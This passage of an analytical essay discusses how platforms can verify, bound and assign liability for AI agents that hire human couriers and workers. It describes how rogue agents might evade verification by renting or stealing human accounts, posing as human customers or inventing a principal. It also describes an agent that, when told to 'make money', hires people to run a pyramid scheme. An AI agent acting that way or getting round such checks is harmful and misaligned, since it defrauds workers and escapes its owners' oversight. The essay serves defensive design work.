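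The review of first payments would alert an owner to each new courier if the agent paid couriers directly. If the agent pays into a marketplace's escrow, the recipient is always the marketplace, so the owner might approve the first payment and never hear about the next fifty couriers. A rule designed for hiring would have to cover who did the work as well as where the money went.

Wang's untested targets are to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The protection fails completely if an agent can reach the signing key by another route, and an agent with its own wallet and no owner would have no reason to use the system. Like the other kinds of proof, the system can only help authorised agents show that they aren't rogue, and can't directly stop agents that are.

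### Responsibility along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues fit permissions and payments into a broader framework for delegation. They think whoever delegates a task should also settle who has authority, who is responsible and how to check the result. If a task is too vague to check, the agent should divide it into smaller ones. The contract should also protect the worker, for example by setting compensation in case the agent cancels the job.

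Their framework would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For riskier tasks, an agent would get permission only for the job at hand, perhaps after a human approved it. A marketplace could apply the same principle by accepting standing permission when an agent hires someone to move a parcel, but requiring approval for the specific hire when the worker has to open an account in their own name.

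Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents hire other agents. Suppose the woman's agent gives the delivery to a logistics company's agent, which hires a courier who loses the parcel. Under the framework, liability follows the contracts, so she would claim against the logistics company, which could then claim against the courier. She couldn't be expected to inspect every subcontractor in a longer chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority.

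An AI agent can't pay damages itself, so it could accept liability only with a company or an insurer behind it. A rogue agent would have neither, and it would have no principal to ask. Enforcing these firebreaks would help platforms expose some rogue agents as well as settle disputes. An agent could still invent a principal, so the platform would need some of the proof described above.

Krook examines who would be liable, mainly under UK law, if a chain like this led to a crime. He considers the user, the AI agent, its developer and the human worker in each of five scenarios, including an agent that commits a crime its user never wanted, a criminal user, and a user nobody can identify. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine.

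Krook's count makes the gap in the law look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario because the law doesn't treat it as a person. That leaves four of the 15 outcomes for people and companies. Krook also counts parties rather than crimes. If a court convicts the user who planned a robbery, it doesn't need to convict the developer too.

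A gap in accountability remains when an agent commits a crime on its own initiative. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired people to run a pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended this, and the workers may not have understood what they were part of.

A worker who doesn't know about the crime is usually not liable, because the law treats them as an "innocent agent". Krook cites an old case in which a man gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who didn't know it was poisoned and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder but not her. A courier who unknowingly moves stolen goods is in a similar position, but might be liable if they deliberately avoided asking awkward questions.

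If the user has hidden their identity, the worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook expects this to give the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Couriers therefore have their own reason to want platforms to know who is hiring them.

Krook bases one proposal on the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be responsible when it escapes, even without being at fault. A similar law for agents could give the founder of the closed company a good reason to switch off her agent. He also proposes strict liability for both users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. This seems fair for users, who choose to run an agent, but harsh for a courier who sees only a message and a price. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people in a chain just to take the blame, and strict liability for couriers could do that.

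Most hires don't involve a crime, and the worker just wants to get paid. South and colleagues discuss "apparent authority", a rule that can bind a principal to something an agent seemed to have permission to do. The woman who asked only for a price might therefore still owe the courier $30. It is unclear how courts will apply the rule to AI agents, but companies can't count on escaping responsibility. Air Canada, for example, argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given a customer, and lost.

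### A verified channel in the large market

A platform could combine several of these measures in a verified channel that accepts only agents with a confirmed principal. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose a similar "agent channel" that separates agents' traffic from other traffic, and suggest attracting agents to it with simpler pages and higher usage limits. An agent channel wouldn't necessarily check for a principal, but a platform could require proof of one.

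In the large market from the earlier example, ten of the 100,000 monthly posts by agents were rogue, and fewer than 1% of the posts the screen flagged were rogue. Now suppose that only authorised agents can move to a verified channel. The table shows what happens to the posts that stay outside it.

| Authorised posts that move | Authorised posts left outside | Wrongly flagged | Rogue posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
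|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | about 100,000 | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 90% | about 10,000 | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 1 | 9 | 90% |

If 99% of authorised posts move into the scheme, about 1,000 of them and ten rogue ones remain outside. The screen is then nearly as useful as it was in the small market, without any improvement to it. The platform's staff would investigate about 19 flags a month instead of 1,009. But if only 90% of authorised posts moved, which would still be impressive for a voluntary scheme, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

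The result also depends on keeping rogue agents out of the channel. Suppose half the rogue posts come through a real person's account, which an agent might rent, steal or get someone to open. Five rogue posts then remain outside the channel. The screen flags four or five of them, along with about ten authorised posts, so about 31% of its flags are right, which is still useful.

The other five rogue posts are now in the verified channel with about 99,000 authorised posts. The same screen would wrongly flag about 990 posts there, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. The staff would probably stop screening the channel, or never start, because verification was meant to let them worry less about it. They would then find fewer than half of the ten rogue posts, whereas the screen could have caught nine if all ten had stayed outside the channel.

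Verification would still be of some use in those five cases, because if something went wrong, the platform would have the name of a real person who had lent out the account or lost control of it. That person might know where the agent's instructions came from or how it had paid for the account. But the platform would have to suspect something before it questioned them.

The calculation also assumes that the authorised posts left outside are typical, and they probably wouldn't be. Companies with ordinary deliveries could easily verify their agents. Those who stayed outside would include hobbyists, people who pay in cryptocurrency and people who want privacy, and their posts might look more suspicious. If a screen wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and only about 8% of its flags would be right.

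A rogue agent could also get around the channel by using a browser to post as one of the site's human customers. The table would miss these posts because it counts only those the platform knows came from agents, and there might be no verified channel for human customers to narrow the search. Chan, Wei and colleagues warned in 2025 that there might be limited time to get agents using separate channels, because agents would soon be able to use websites made for people. Many agents can do that now, so a platform that verified only agents would give rogue ones a reason to pose as humans. Checking whoever funds an account, human or not, would close more of this gap.

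### A verified owner who isn't watching

If a platform can trace a hire to a bakery owner with a confirmed identity and a valid signature, it knows who answers for the hire, but not whether she wanted it. Verification can rule out a rogue hire if nobody has borrowed or stolen her credentials, but not any other kind of hire.

Checking the job against a signed permission would catch some agents that exceed their authority, but it wouldn't help if the permission was too broad. If an attacker had taken over the bakery's agent through prompt injection, the signature would still be genuine and would lead to someone who had done nothing wrong. For similar reasons, Chan, Kolt and colleagues say investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A thief could use a copied ID to get an innocent person blamed.

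Asking the owner to confirm every hire would be safer only if she read the requests. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they approve them without looking. Zhu and Cai similarly caution that a button that lets a human take over does not prove that the human has effective control. A platform could have a confirmation for every hire without knowing whether anyone had thought about it.

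Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine tasks through and asking people to think harder about unusual ones. The bakery's agent could rehire its regular driver without interrupting anyone, but the owner would have to type why the shop needs painting before the agent hired a decorator. That explanation would be better evidence of approval than another tap on "confirm".

Platforms could also send owners a receipt after each hire, with an easy way to report a mistake. Geoffrey Fowler discovered his agent's unwanted egg delivery through an alert from his credit card app. To catch abandoned agents, platforms could ask each year for confirmation that someone is still in charge, which might work better than a thorough check when the account opens. The owner of a working agent could answer in a minute. If nobody answered, the platform could pause the account, which would at worst inconvenience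 an owner who had overlooked the request.

### Privacy and small platforms

A list of someone's hires might show where they live, when they are away and which clinic they send a courier to. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider could track an agent's activity across many services. Chan, Kolt and colleagues add that hackers might steal records linking agents to their users, or that governments might force companies to hand the records over.

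Some people have good reasons to hire anonymously. Someone leaving a violent partner might want a stranger to collect their belongings, and a whistleblower might want a courier to take documents to a journalist. Banning all unverified requesters would hurt these people, and a rogue agent could still hire through a borrowed account.

South and colleagues discuss one way to reduce the harm, which is to use digital credentials that reveal only what is necessary. A requester could then prove that a real person was responsible without giving a name. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only in certain circumstances, such as a legal dispute. That would be enough for most workers, who don't need to know who owns a parcel unless something goes wrong. But the intermediary would still have a list of names, and somebody would have to decide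 who could see it.

A small platform with three employees probably couldn't build its own identity system, so it would have to rely on a large provider and ask customers to go through another login. Some customers might leave for a competitor with fewer checks. Rogue agents could go there too, so one careful platform might reduce rogue hiring on its own service without reducing it overall.

People who run their own agents could lose out as well, because they have no AI company to issue them an ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. That would make IDs easy to get, but the service would have to check that a real person was behind each request, or a rogue agent could use it too.

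Limiting unverified accounts seems better than banning them. A platform could allow each account a few small jobs a month and require proof of a principal for anything larger, or for any job in which a worker opens an account or rents a server. This would protect most of the people who need privacy and make it harder for a rogue agent to hire at scale, though the agent could still hire someone for a small job, such as moving a parcel for $30.
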